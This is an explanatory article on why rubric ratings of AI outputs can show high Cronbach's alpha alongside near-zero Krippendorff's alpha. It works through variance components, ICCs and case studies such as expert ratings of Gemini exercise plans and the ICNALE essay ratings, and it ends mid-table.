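# Inter-annotator agreement when rating AI outputs: why high internal consistency can coexist with near-zero Krippendorff's alpha

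## Cronbach's alpha and Krippendorff's alpha, computed on one small table

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same material separately reach the same judgments. Researchers in content analysis, who sort newspaper articles or speeches into categories, have long measured it to find out whether other coders would have sorted the material the same way. Evaluators of AI systems have the same problem because much of what a language model writes has no answer key. Developers and researchers instead ask people or another language model (an LLM judge) to score it, usually using a rubric that lists criteria such as accuracy, clarity or safety, each with its own scale.

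Two statistics used in reports on AI output ratings have names that are easy to confuse. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, which is how closely scores on the rubric's criteria rise and fall together. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, which is how close different raters' scores are for the same AI output. The first can be near 1 and the second near 0 on the same set of scores, even in a table of only 24.

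### The rating table

Rubric ratings have three dimensions: responses (the AI outputs), raters (people or models), and items (the rubric criteria, each scored separately). A rater's total score for a response is the sum of the item scores. In the example below, two raters score four responses on three items, each from 1 to 5.

| Response | Rater A: items 1, 2, 3 | Rater A: total | Rater B: items 1, 2, 3 | Rater B: total |
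|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 5 | 14 | 4, 4, 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 3 | 11 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 5, 4, 5 | 14 |

If either rater scores a response high on one rubric item, that rater also scores it high on the other two. But Rater B gives the highest scores to Response 4, while Rater A gives it the lowest.

Authors use the word "item" for different things. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes "items judged" for what are called responses here. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, items are the questions of a benchmark, and the three dimensions are models, questions and raters. Anyone who borrows a formula from either work has to check what the rows and columns represent.

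### Cronbach's alpha

The American psychometrician Lee Cronbach made this coefficient popular with a paper of 1951. For a rubric with k items the formula is:

Cronbach's alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Variance is the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by the number of scores minus one. The formula compares the sum of the item variances with the variance of the total score. If the items are uncorrelated, high scores on one tend to offset low scores on another, so the two quantities are equal and the coefficient is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies more and the coefficient rises, reaching 1 when the items are exact copies of one another.

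For Rater A the pieces are these:

| Column | Scores | Mean | Sum of squared deviations | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3.00 | 10.00 | 3.33 |
| Item 2 | 4, 4, 2, 1 | 2.75 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| Item 3 | 5, 3, 2, 1 | 2.75 | 8.75 | 2.92 |
| Total | 14, 11, 6, 3 | 8.50 | 73.00 | 24.33 |

The three item variances sum to 8.50. The variance of the totals is 24.33, nearly three times as large, and the difference comes entirely from covariance between the items. Cronbach's alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 8.50/24.33) = 1.5 × .651 = .98.

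Rater B gave the same four rows of item scores as Rater A, but to different responses. For example, B gave Response 1 the 4, 4, 3 that A gave Response 2. Because the rows are the same, Cronbach's alpha for B is also .98. It is still .98 if an evaluator stacks both raters' rows into one table of eight rows. The calculation never compares A's score for a response with B's score for the same response.

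Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items as well as with their correlation. If every pair of items correlates at .30 and the items have equal variances, a rubric of three items has an alpha of .56 and a rubric of ten has .81. A high value also doesn't mean that the items measure one thing. If six items each have variance 10 and every pair has a covariance (the unscaled form of a correlation) of 3, Cronbach's alpha is .72. It is still .72 if three of the items concern accuracy and three concern tone, with covariances of 6 within each group and 1 across groups. Stanford AIMS Lab adds that a benchmark with a value of .95 might be a reliable measure of contamination, meaning how much of the test was in a model's training data.

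### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's coefficient starts from disagreement:

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two scores that different raters gave the same response. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two scores, whichever responses they belong to. For numerical scores, the distance is the squared difference.

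A's and B's total scores differ by 3 points on Response 1, 5 on Response 2, 3 on Response 3 and 11 on Response 4. The squared differences are 9, 25, 9 and 121, which sum to 164. The observed disagreement is their mean over the four responses, 41.

For the expected disagreement, put all eight totals in one pool, which then contains 3, 6, 11 and 14 twice each. Eight numbers make 28 pairs. Four of these pair a number with its twin and contribute nothing. The remaining 24 consist of six combinations, each occurring four times:

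- 3 and 6: squared difference 9
- 3 and 11: 64
- 3 and 14: 121
- 6 and 11: 25
- 6 and 14: 64
- 11 and 14: 9

These sum to 292. Multiplying by 4 and dividing by the 28 pairs gives 41.7, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 41/41.7 = .02. Two scores for the same response are about as far apart as two scores drawn at random from the pool.

Krippendorff's alpha is also near zero when computed on each item separately (.04, .09 and −.10). Four responses are too few for a stable estimate. Response 4 alone accounts for 121 of the 164 points of squared disagreement, and without it Krippendorff's alpha on the totals would be .58.

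Software may print different values for the two disagreements. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), an article on a package for the statistical language R, defines each as half the value used here, which gives 20.5 and 20.9. Their ratio, and so the coefficient, stays the same.

Krippendorff's alpha depends heavily on the comparison with chance. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers, Meg and Owen, mark ten units with a 0 or a 1 and agree on six of them. Because 14 of their 20 marks are zeros, they would agree often even if they marked at random, so Krippendorff's alpha is only .095 despite 60 percent agreement. A value of 0 means that the scores bear no statistical relation to the responses they describe. Negative values mean that raters disagree more than they would by chance.

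Krippendorff's alpha treats raters as interchangeable and works with any number of them. It also allows missing ratings, using every response that at least two raters have scored, so it suits projects in which each rater sees only part of the material.

### Nominal, ordinal and interval distances

The choice of distance can change Krippendorff's alpha a lot. The squared difference used above is the interval distance. The nominal distance treats all mismatches equally, so a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. The ordinal distance lies between these two and depends on rank. Krippendorff's version counts the scores in the data that fall between two ranks, adds half of those at each end, and squares the total, so a step along the scale counts for more where more of the scores fall. Hughes lists a simpler ordinal distance that puts neighboring ranks equally far apart, so studies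 have reason to name their formula as well as their coefficient.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, computed Krippendorff's alpha on one dataset using several distances. Five observers read 40 newspaper articles about a political race and rated how strong each article made the challenger look, on a scale from 0 to 3. Alpha was .48 with the nominal distance and .76 with both the ordinal and the interval distance. Most disagreements were only one step apart, which the nominal distance counts as full disagreements and the other two give much less weight.

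For the totals in the four-response table, Krippendorff's alpha is −.17 with the nominal distance, −.05 with the ordinal and .02 with the interval, so none of the three raises it far above zero. Strictly speaking, a rubric score from 1 to 5 is a rank, since nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. But adding item scores into a total already assumes equal steps, and the interval distance fits that assumption.

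Many AI studies report close relatives of nominal Krippendorff's alpha instead. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, by Artstein and Poesio, shows that nominal alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected agreement coefficient for any number of raters, and that the two converge as the data grow. For two raters, nominal alpha nearly equals Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement from the raters' pooled scores. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates the two-rater case with Cohen's kappa, but that coefficient computes chance agreement from each rater's own distribution of scores. This mistake seldom changes the result much. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, where two coders agree on 70 of 100 utterances, Scott's pi is .341 and Cohen's kappa is .348.

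### The intraclass correlation

Other studies report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between responses. If the ICC for one rater is .60, those differences account for 60 percent of the variance in single scores, and the raters and noise account for the other 40 percent.

Hughes shows that Krippendorff's alpha with the interval distance is the one-rater ICC when each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the response and random error. Halving both disagreements in the calculation above gives the variance within responses, 20.5, and the total variance, 20.9, so alpha is 1 − 20.5/20.9, or .02.

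An ICC can also describe the mean of several raters, and that figure is higher whenever the one-rater figure is above zero, because part of the raters' error cancels in the averaging. The Spearman–Brown formula links the two:

ICC for the mean of n raters = n × ICC for one rater / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC for one rater)

Stanford AIMS Lab gives this formula for lengthening a test, and the same algebra applies to adding raters to a panel. When the one-rater ICC is .30, the mean of ten raters has an ICC of .81. Both values describe the same people doing the same work, so readers can learn very little from an ICC unless they know whether it applies to one rater or to the mean of several. In the four-response table, averaging the two raters hardly helps, giving an ICC of about .03.

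A report should also state which version of the ICC it uses. As James explains, some versions require absolute agreement and others only consistency. The consistency versions ignore a constant gap between raters, such as one rater scoring everything two points lower than another.

Cronbach's alpha also belongs to this family if the analyst puts raters in the columns instead of items. It then equals the consistency ICC for the mean of the raters. Hayes and Krippendorff accept it as a measure of how reliable that mean is, but reject it as a measure of agreement, since raters can be consistent without giving the same scores. In the example, A's and B's totals each have a variance of 24.33, and their sums for the four responses (25, 17, 9 and 17) have a variance of 42.67. The formula gives 2 × (1 − 48.67/42.67) = −.28. A paper could therefore correctly report a Cronbach's alpha of .98 for these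 24 scores with items in the columns, or −.28 with raters in the columns. From here on, Cronbach's alpha has items in the columns unless otherwise stated.

### The customary cut-offs

The customary range for Cronbach's alpha is about .70 to .90, a rule of thumb from psychological testing that does not follow from the formula. Researchers tend to accept the lower end for exploratory work and want the upper end when they use a score to make a decision about an individual. James reports a single threshold, above .75 for strong values, and attributes it to psychometric and medical research.

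The cut-offs for Krippendorff's alpha are easier to trace. Artstein and Poesio attribute them to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Data with an alpha above .800 count as reliable, and values between .667 and .800 allow tentative conclusions. A 1996 article by Jean Carletta introduced the rule to computational linguistics, where researchers came to apply it more rigidly. Krippendorff's original wording was cautious about the lower cut-off, and he later called even .800 "a pretty low standard".

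Krippendorff's reason for choosing .800 was specific to content analysis, where researchers correlate one hand-coded variable with another. According to Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, he observed that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when agreement on the coding is below that level. His argument also depends on disagreement being random noise. Neither condition obviously holds for ratings of AI responses, and evaluators disagree about how strictly to apply the cut-offs.

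Some researchers use more lenient scales. Hughes interprets Krippendorff's alpha using bands that medical researchers often apply to kappa coefficients, in which values from .6 to .8 are "substantial" agreement. An alpha of .65 would be substantial on this scale but below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions.

The uncertainty interval around a single estimate can also include a reliability cutoff. For the newspaper data, Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the judgments 10,000 times and obtained a 95 percent interval from .71 to .81 around their ordinal alpha of .76. The chance that the true value was below .70 was about 1 percent, and the chance that it was below .80 was about 95 percent.

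## Why the two statistics can point in opposite directions

The split in the four-response table also appears in published evaluations. In *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to score exercise plans written by Google's Gemini 2.5. Cronbach's alpha was above .92 for every expert, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the experts was .139. That ICC is for the mean of the three experts' scores, and it would be lower for a single expert's scores.

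### The exercise-prescription study

The researchers invented three patients: a man with type 2 diabetes and obesity, a woman with knee osteoarthritis and a risk of falling, and a man recovering from colon cancer surgery. They wrote three prompts for each patient. The Stage 1 prompt gave only basic information, Stage 2 added international exercise guidelines, and Stage 3 also fixed the format of the answer. Gemini answered each prompt five times in fresh sessions, which produced 45 plans.

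All three raters held doctorates in sports medicine or clinical exercise science. After a short calibration session, they worked independently and scored every plan on ten items from 1 to 5. They saw the plans in random order and did not know which prompt had produced each one. The total score was the mean of the ten items.

Cronbach's alpha was .923 for Expert 1, .943 for Expert 2 and .923 for Expert 3. The label of the agreement coefficient, ICC(2,3), needs some unpacking. The 2 stands for a model that requires absolute agreement and treats the raters as a sample from a larger population, and the 3 stands for the mean of three raters. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives the value for a single expert:

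.139 / (3 − 2 × .139) = .05

Only about 5 percent of the variance in single experts' total scores came from differences between the plans. The 95 percent interval is −.350 to .482 for the mean of three experts, which converts to −.09 to .24 for one expert. The data are compatible with no agreement or weak agreement, but not with agreement near the usual cut-offs.

The item scores show the same picture. The last column applies the same conversion.

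| Item | ICC(2,3) | 95% interval | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | .384 | .015 to .635 | .17 |
| Completeness | .237 | −.224 to .548 | .09 |
| Detail reflection | .236 | −.145 to .525 | .09 |
| Safety | .201 | −.142 to .485 | .08 |
| Reproducibility | .152 | −.311 to .485 | .06 |
| Feasibility | .020 | −.501 to .401 | .01 |
| Personalization | .015 | −.479 to .389 | .01 |
| Logical consistency | −.005 | −.654 to .416 | .00 |
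| Guideline alignment | −.358 | −1.230 to .209 | −.10 |
| Specificity | −.432 | −1.237 to .136 | −.11 |

Only clarity has an interval entirely above zero. The lowest values are for two of the more technical items, guideline alignment and specificity (the frequency, intensity, type and progression of the exercise).

Choi and colleagues consider the two results compatible. They take the high Cronbach's alpha to show that each expert applied the rubric consistently, and the low ICC to suggest that the experts interpreted or weighted the items differently. Two of the researchers also coded the experts' written comments and found that some experts had put safety contraindications first, while others cared more about feasibility and how the exercise progressed.

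The published means don't support the article's other, simpler explanation, that Expert 2 "consistently assigned lower scores" than the other two. Expert 2 gave the highest average of the three for the Stage 3 diabetes plans (4.34, against 3.78 and 3.62) but by far the lowest for the Stage 3 knee plans (2.96, against 4.20 and 4.12). Expert 2 was somewhat stricter on average, but a constant gap can't explain scores about 0.6 points above the others on one set of plans and 1.2 points below them on another.

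The study is small, and its 45 plans came from only nine prompts, so they may have resembled one another more than 45 unrelated plans would. The reproducibility item asked about consistency across repetitions, but the experts did not know which plans were repetitions of one another. These limitations do not affect the arithmetic of the two coefficients, which would allow the same result in a much larger study.

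### Six sources of variance

Stanford AIMS Lab explains that generalizability theory treats the raters and items in a study as a sample of all those the evaluator might have used, and considers a score dependable to the extent that it would hold up with a different sample. The theory assigns a share of the variance in scores to each way the choice of sample could distort them.

Cronbach helped to develop generalizability theory. He had called his 1951 coefficient "alpha" because he imagined a series of companions that would measure consistency over occasions and other conditions instead of over items, but he never wrote the papers on them. In notes published decades later, Cronbach (2004) doubted that alpha was the best way to judge an instrument's reliability, and he placed it within generalizability theory as a tool for a small part of the problem.

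For rubric ratings, the variance has six components that matter here:

| Symbol | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Response | Every rater finds Plan 7 better than Plan 8 |
| r | Rater | One rater scores everything lower (strictness) |
| pr | Response and rater | One rater likes Plan 7 more than the others do, on all items |
| pi | Response and item | Every rater finds Plan 7 clear but unsafe |
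| ri | Rater and item | One rater is strict about safety in every plan |
| e | Residual | One rater's score for one item of one plan, including slips |

The letter p stands for "person" because the theory developed around people taking tests. A full list has a seventh component, for items on which everyone gives higher or lower scores. It drops out here because neither statistic compares scores on different items. If the effects are independent, their variances sum to the variance of the scores.

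The pr component covers anything that raises or lowers all of one rater's scores for one response relative to the other raters' scores. One psychological explanation is a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of the response influences their score on each item. But a rater with firm and unusual standards would also produce it, as would a rater who was tired while scoring Plan 7 and marked it down on every item. If each rater scores each response only once, researchers cannot tell whether the pattern reflects a stable opinion or a temporary state such as tiredness.

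### What each coefficient counts as true score

A reliability coefficient divides variance into a part treated as real, traditionally called the true score, and a part treated as error. Cronbach's alpha and agreement coefficients differ in which part includes pr.

When a single rater's scores are arranged with responses in rows and items in columns, the rater's strictness is the same in every row, so r adds no variance. Any extra strictness on one item is the same throughout that item's column, so ri adds none either. The variance of one item's scores across responses is therefore p + pr + pi + e.

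Two items on the same rater's form have p and pr in common, so the covariance between them is p + pr. For k items, the sum of the item variances is k(p + pr + pi + e), and the variance of the total is k²(p + pr) + k(pi + e). Putting both into the formula for Cronbach's alpha and simplifying gives:

Cronbach's alpha for one rater = (p + pr) / (p + pr + (pi + e)/k)

The numerator includes all of pr, so a rater's individual view of a response counts as true score, just as the quality that all raters see does.

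For agreement, the comparison is between two raters who score the same response on the same item. Their scores have only p and pi in common:

Single-item agreement = (p + pi) / (p + pi + r + ri + pr + e)

Now pr is in the denominator only, together with strictness and the residual.

Suppose the components have these values, which add up to 1:

| p | r | pr | pi | ri | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
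| .02 | .10 | .60 | .01 | .02 | .25 |

With ten items, Cronbach's alpha for one rater is .62 / (.62 + .26/10) = .62/.646, or .96. Single-item agreement is .03/1.00, or .03. Each rater in this example has strong views about the responses and expresses them on every item, but the raters hardly agree with one another.

Changing pr while leaving the other components alone moves the two statistics in opposite directions:

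| pr | Cronbach's alpha, one rater | Single-item agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .43 | .08 |
| .10 | .82 | .06 |
| .30 | .92 | .04 |
| .60 | .96 | .03 |

An evaluator who looked only at Cronbach's alpha would think that the ratings improved from the first row to the last. Most of the increase comes early, when a pr of .10, the same size as the strictness component, raises Cronbach's alpha from .43 to .82.

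The comparison is closest when both coefficients describe the same score. Stanford AIMS Lab give a formula for the generalizability coefficient, which measures how well a total score would rank the responses if other raters and other items had produced it:

G = p / (p + pi/number of items + pr/number of raters + e/(number of items × number of raters))

For one rater and ten items, this is .02/.646, or .03. Cronbach's alpha has the same denominator as G, but its numerator is .62 instead of .02 because it also includes pr.

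A longer rubric cannot close this gap. Going from ten items to thirty raises Cronbach's alpha from .96 to .99, because more of the residual cancels in the total. But pr affects all items alike, so it doesn't cancel. However many items the rubric has, agreement for one rater's total score cannot exceed p / (p + r + pr), which is .02/.72, or still .03.

The results for the exercise plans fit this account. A Cronbach's alpha of .923 means that about 92 percent of the variance in Expert 1's total scores was p + pr, while the ICC implies that the experts had only about 5 percent in common. Some of this gap comes from differences in the experts' strictness, which the ICC counts as error. But judging by how Expert 2's scores varied, most of it is pr.

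This also limits what a high Cronbach's alpha can show about the quality of the ratings. Choi and colleagues conclude from their values that the experts' scoring was unlikely to be arbitrary. The values do rule out experts who scored each item at random, but an expert who formed an arbitrary opinion of each plan and then gave similar scores on all ten items would still have a high Cronbach's alpha. The argument that the experts judged the plans in an orderly way therefore has to rest on the written comments.

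### Four ways of computing Cronbach's alpha

To compute Cronbach's alpha, researchers must flatten rubric ratings into rows and columns, which they can do in several ways. The values below assume the same components as before, ten items and three raters who score every response.

| Version | Rows | Columns | True score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | Responses | Items | p + pr | .96 |
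| All rating forms pooled | Every response by every rater | Items | p + r + pr | .96 |
| Items averaged over raters | Responses | Item means | p + pr/3 | .96 |
| Raters in place of items | Responses | Raters' total scores | p + pi/10 | .09 |

Pooling the forms again gives a Cronbach's alpha of .96, but it counts differences in rater strictness as true-score variance. Each row is now one rater's form for one response, and a strict rater gives low scores on all ten items, so strictness makes the items correlate. In an extreme case, a large group of raters might see no difference between the responses, with strictness accounting for half of the variance in their item scores and residual noise for the other half. Each rater's own alpha would be about 0. The pooled alpha would be .50 / (.50 + .50/10), or .91, even though the scores contain no information about the responses.

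Averaging each item over the three raters first cancels some of their disagreement, but not enough to matter for the coefficient. It cuts pr from .60 to .20 and the residual from .25 to .08, which gives a coefficient of .22 / (.22 + .093/10) = .96. Of the .22 that counts as true score, .20 is what remains of the raters' private views and only .02 is the quality they all see, so .96 greatly overstates the reliability of the panel's scores.

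When the raters are the columns, each column contains one rater's total scores, divided by ten to keep them on the scale of a single item. Each column has a variance of .646, but the covariance between two columns is only .021, the sum of p and a tenth of pi. The formula gives 3 × .021 / (.646 + 2 × .021), or .09. This is the only one of the four versions that depends on whether the raters rank the responses alike.

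In a report, "Cronbach's alpha = .96" for a panel could refer to any of the first three versions. Readers can't tell which one from the value alone, so they need to know what the rows and columns contained.

### Raters in the columns: the ICNALE ratings

The version with raters in the columns is common in language testing. The International Corpus Network of Asian Learners of English (ICNALE), which includes a large collection of ratings of student English, shows how it behaves. The students' writing and speech are not AI output, but the rating task is similar. In one part of the collection, 80 raters scored 140 essays on ten items and gave each an overall mark out of 100. Few datasets have so many raters for every text.

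*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) reports that Krippendorff's alpha for the essay scores was between .17 and .28 for the ten items and .30 for the overall mark. This is poor agreement by any of the usual standards.

For the same scores, Cronbach's alpha would look excellent if it were computed with the 80 raters as columns. If we treat Krippendorff's alpha as a one-rater ICC and apply the Spearman–Brown formula with 80 raters, .17 becomes .94 and .30 becomes .97. Both coefficients are correct, but Krippendorff's alpha describes the reliability of a single rater's scores, while Cronbach's alpha describes the reliability of the average across all 80.

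Ishikawa (2023), in *Effects of Raters' L1, Assessment Experience, and Teaching Experience on their Assessment*, reports Cronbach's alpha for the project's ratings of 60 speeches by Chinese, Japanese and Thai students. He divided 60 raters into groups by first language and used the coefficient to compare the groups' reliability, treating .70 as the minimum acceptable value. However, the groups differed in size, and Cronbach's alpha calculated across raters rises with the number of raters, just as the usual version rises with the number of items. The table gives his values for the Japanese students' speeches and the equivalent values for a single rater.

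| Raters' first language | Number of raters | Cronbach's alpha | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| English or Filipino | 17 | .82 | .21 |
| Chinese | 10 | .93 | .57 |
| Japanese | 9 | .93 | .60 |
| Thai | 5 | .54 | .19 |
| Other | 19 | .93 | .41 |

Ishikawa names the Thai raters as the exception to an otherwise satisfactory result. Individually, they were about as consistent with one another as the English and Filipino raters, whose Cronbach's alpha of .82 is high mostly because there were 17 of them. On the Chinese students' speeches, the Thai raters had a lower alpha (.66 against .82) but a higher single-rater reliability (.28 against .21). These figures are rough because there were only five Thai raters, but the published coefficients do not show that this group was worse.

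Even with raters in the columns, Cronbach's alpha is unaffected when one rater is stricter than another by a constant amount. The formula uses the variance of each column and the variance of the row sums, and subtracting the same number from a whole column changes neither. Suppose Rater A gives four responses a 5, 4, 4 and 3, and Rater B gives them a 3, 2, 2 and 1. Cronbach's alpha is 1.00. Krippendorff's alpha is −.17, because the two raters are 2 points apart on every response, while pairs of scores drawn from all eight are closer together than that on average.

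Bannò and colleagues make this point about the ICNALE ratings and choose Krippendorff's alpha for that reason. For the same reason, Cronbach's alpha matches the consistency version of the ICC, ICC(3,k), rather than the one-way version James ties it to. Unlike ICC(3,k), the one-way version counts differences in raters' strictness as error.

In the essay data, though, strictness can explain only a little of the low agreement. Ishikawa (2024), in *The ICNALE Global Rating Archives*, describes a rule that required each rater's overall marks to have an average between 45 and 55 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) between 20 and 30. The rating sheet displayed both figures so raters could check them. If everyone complied, the variance between raters' averages was at most 25 and the variance within each rater's marks was at least 400, so strictness would account for no more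 than about 6 percent of the total variance. For the ten items, the permitted ranges were wider relative to the scale, and strictness could account for up to about 20 percent.

The possible reasons Bannò and colleagues give for their low values include differences in severity, inconsistent use of the scale, and different readings of the criteria. The rule makes the last two much more likely. The variance behind the disagreement over the essays is mainly pr and residual, so a coefficient that ignored severity would still be low for a single rater.

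They then selected 12 of the 80 raters. These raters' scores fitted a statistical model of strictness and writing ability on every item. Krippendorff's alpha for the overall mark rose from .30 to .58. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the 12 raters' average score a reliability of .94, slightly below the .97 for all 80. The full panel would therefore probably look better by Cronbach's alpha with raters in the columns, even though the selected raters look better by Krippendorff's alpha.

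### How strictness can make Krippendorff's alpha negative

With the interval distance, Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as the one-rater ICC, so the variance components describe it too. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, sets out the two estimators:

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − W / T

One-way ICC = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1) × W)

Here n is the number of raters, W is the variance of the scores within responses, T is the variance of all scores pooled together, and B is n times the variance of the response means. For the total scores in the four-response table, the first formula gives .017 and the second gives .020.

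The small gap arises because T slightly underestimates the total variance. Several scores in the pool belong to the same response, so the pool varies less than the same number of unrelated scores would. Hughes shows that the shortfall depends on the numbers of responses and raters. In his simulations with 16 responses and 4 raters, Krippendorff's alpha was too low by at most about 10 percent of its true value. With 4 responses and 16 raters, it was too low by up to about 30 percent. For a table the size of the exercise study's, with 45 responses and 3 raters, T captures over 98 percent of the variance between responses, and the two coefficients are practically the same.

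The one-way model has no separate term for raters, so it counts differences in their strictness as error. That is reasonable for a measure of agreement, but it can push Krippendorff's alpha below zero when the same few raters score everything. Suppose one rater gives ten responses a 4 and another gives all ten a 2. The scores differ by 2 points on every response, so the observed disagreement, measured as the squared difference, is 4. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all 190 pairs of the twenty scores. Only 100 of these pairs combine a 4 with a 2. The other 90 combine two identical scores from the same rater and add nothing. The expected disagreement is therefore 400/190, or 2.11, and alpha is 1 − 4/2.11 = −.90.

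Neither rater in this example distinguishes between the responses, so they don't disagree about which are better. Alpha is negative because two scores for the same response always come from different raters, while two scores from the pool often come from the same rater. With more responses, alpha would approach −1. Krippendorff gives systematic disagreement and sampling error as the two sources of negative values, and a constant gap between raters is systematic disagreement in this sense. A negative value may therefore reflect a difference in strictness rather than opposite views of quality.

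Milder cases follow the same logic. When the same raters score many responses, Krippendorff's alpha for one item is expected to fall below zero once the strictness components, r + ri, exceed p + pi multiplied by the number of raters. In the worked example, r + ri is .12 and three times p + pi is .09, so alpha would be about −.01 with three raters. If new raters were drawn for each response, alpha would be the .03 calculated earlier.

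ICC(2,1), the single-rater form of the two-way ICC in the exercise study, estimates differences in strictness separately and adds them only to the denominator. Unlike with the one-way ICC, these differences can lower the coefficient towards zero but not below it. When one rater gives only 4s and the other only 2s, the one-way ICC is −1.00 and ICC(2,1) is 0. One strict expert therefore cannot explain the negative values that Choi and colleagues found for guideline alignment and specificity. Either the experts ranked the plans in partly opposite orders on these two items, or the values are negative by chance, which is possible given the wide intervals.

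## The view that raters score one overall impression

When a rater gives similar scores on all ten items, one explanation is the halo effect, in which a single overall impression determines every score. On this view, a high Cronbach's alpha indicates a fault in the ratings, and the ten items provide little more information than one.

If k items have equal variances, their average varies as much as the average of k − (k − 1) × Cronbach's alpha unrelated items. For the three experts who scored the exercise plans, that number is only 1.5 to 1.7.

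To explain why raters disagree, the view needs two premises, that each rater scores every item from one overall impression (halo) and that these impressions differ from rater to rater. If every rater formed the same impression of each response, halo would make both Cronbach's alpha and Krippendorff's alpha high. Most of the evidence for both premises comes from research on people who rate other people at work.

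### From Thorndike to job-performance ratings

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after looking at ratings of military officers and cadets. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of his figures. One judge's intelligence scores for 137 aviation cadets correlated at .58 with his scores for leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. The correlation with physique is the most telling, since there is no obvious reason for a cadet's build to follow his intelligence that closely. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, recall Thorndike's conclusion that raters could not judge each of a person's qualities separately.

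The textbook already treated the absence of halo as a criterion for choosing between rating methods. Some AI evaluators also guard against halo today. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, the LLM judges score one criterion at a time by default, a precaution that goes back to Thorndike.

Employers later produced far more data than Thorndike had, because many of them ask supervisors to rate staff on several dimensions of performance. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled the published reliability estimates. For supervisors' ratings of overall performance they found:

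| Comparison | Mean reliability | Estimates | Total sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items within one supervisor's form (Cronbach's alpha) | .86 | 89 | 17,899 |
| Same supervisor on two occasions | .81 | 12 | 1,374 |
| Two supervisors (correlation) | .52 | 40 | 14,650 |

Subtracting the last row from the first suggests that about a third of the variance in one supervisor's total score is consistent across the form but not shared with a second supervisor. Most of that third seems to be stable, because the same supervisor's scores on two occasions correlate at .81. The subtraction is rough because the three figures come from different sets of studies. The gap between consistency and agreement is also much smaller here than in the exercise study, since the correlation of .52 between raters is well above zero.

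*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) found a wider gap. Its two datasets covered 2,350 and 2,142 managers, each rated on three dimensions by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The individual rater accounted for 62 percent of the variance in ratings in one dataset and 53 percent in the other. The manager's actual performance, general and dimension-specific together, accounted for 21 and 25 percent, and random error for 11 and 18 percent.

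The rater effect in these figures is close to the pr component of the previous section. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) defines it as all of one rater's scores varying together but not with other raters' scores. The paper lists names psychologists have given this effect over a century, including halo error, logical error, overall rater bias, correlational bias and illusory halo. Unlike in the AI studies, different managers are mostly rated by different people, their own bosses and subordinates. A strict boss therefore lowers all of one manager's scores and few of anyone else's, so some of the 62 and 53 percent is strictness.

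Hoffman and colleagues also argue that earlier researchers treated too much of the rater effect as purely individual. In a meta-analysis they cite, ratings from people in the same role correlated at .40 on average, compared with .22 for people in different roles. Two bosses may see the same side of a manager, in which case part of the effect would come from their shared perspective.

Jackson and colleagues analyzed supervisors' ratings in two newer samples. Rater-related effects again explained the most variance, over 49 percent. A general effect of the employee explained over 27 percent, and the separate dimensions explained between 1 and 11 percent. The small share explained by the dimensions is the best support for the claim that a long form yields little more than one score, because differences between the dimensions are the only reason to have more than one.

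### Responses that are good on every item

The main objection is that the qualities on a rubric often go together. An accurate response is likely to be clear and complete too, while a confused one will probably fail on all three. Raters who judged each item separately and correctly would then produce a high Cronbach's alpha without any halo effect. Its value would also depend on which responses the evaluator chose, because a mixture of excellent and hopeless ones makes the items correlate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about reliability coefficients that evaluators read as a property of the judge.

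Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, distinguish true halo, the actual correlation between the qualities, from halo error, the effect of the rater's general impression on the specific scores. The two were unrelated in their data on job performance, so an evaluator can't predict how much halo error to expect from knowing that some qualities truly go together.

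Researchers can compare correlations within a rater to correlations between raters to tell whether two qualities really go together or each rater is scoring one overall impression. Suppose two raters score every response. If accuracy and clarity really go together, Rater A's accuracy scores should correlate with Rater B's clarity scores almost as highly as with A's own clarity scores. If the link exists only in each rater's impression, the correlation should mostly disappear when the two scores come from different raters.

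The variance components from the previous section show how large the difference can be. The third column below uses the earlier values, with pr at .60 and p at .02. The fourth column swaps only those two values. Each correlation is the sum of the components that the two scores share, divided by .88, the variance of one rater's scores on one item (p + pr + pi + e). In the first row, for example, .62/.88 is .70.

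| Two scores for the same response | Components in common | Correlation with private impressions | Correlation with shared quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, different items | p + pr | .70 | .70 |
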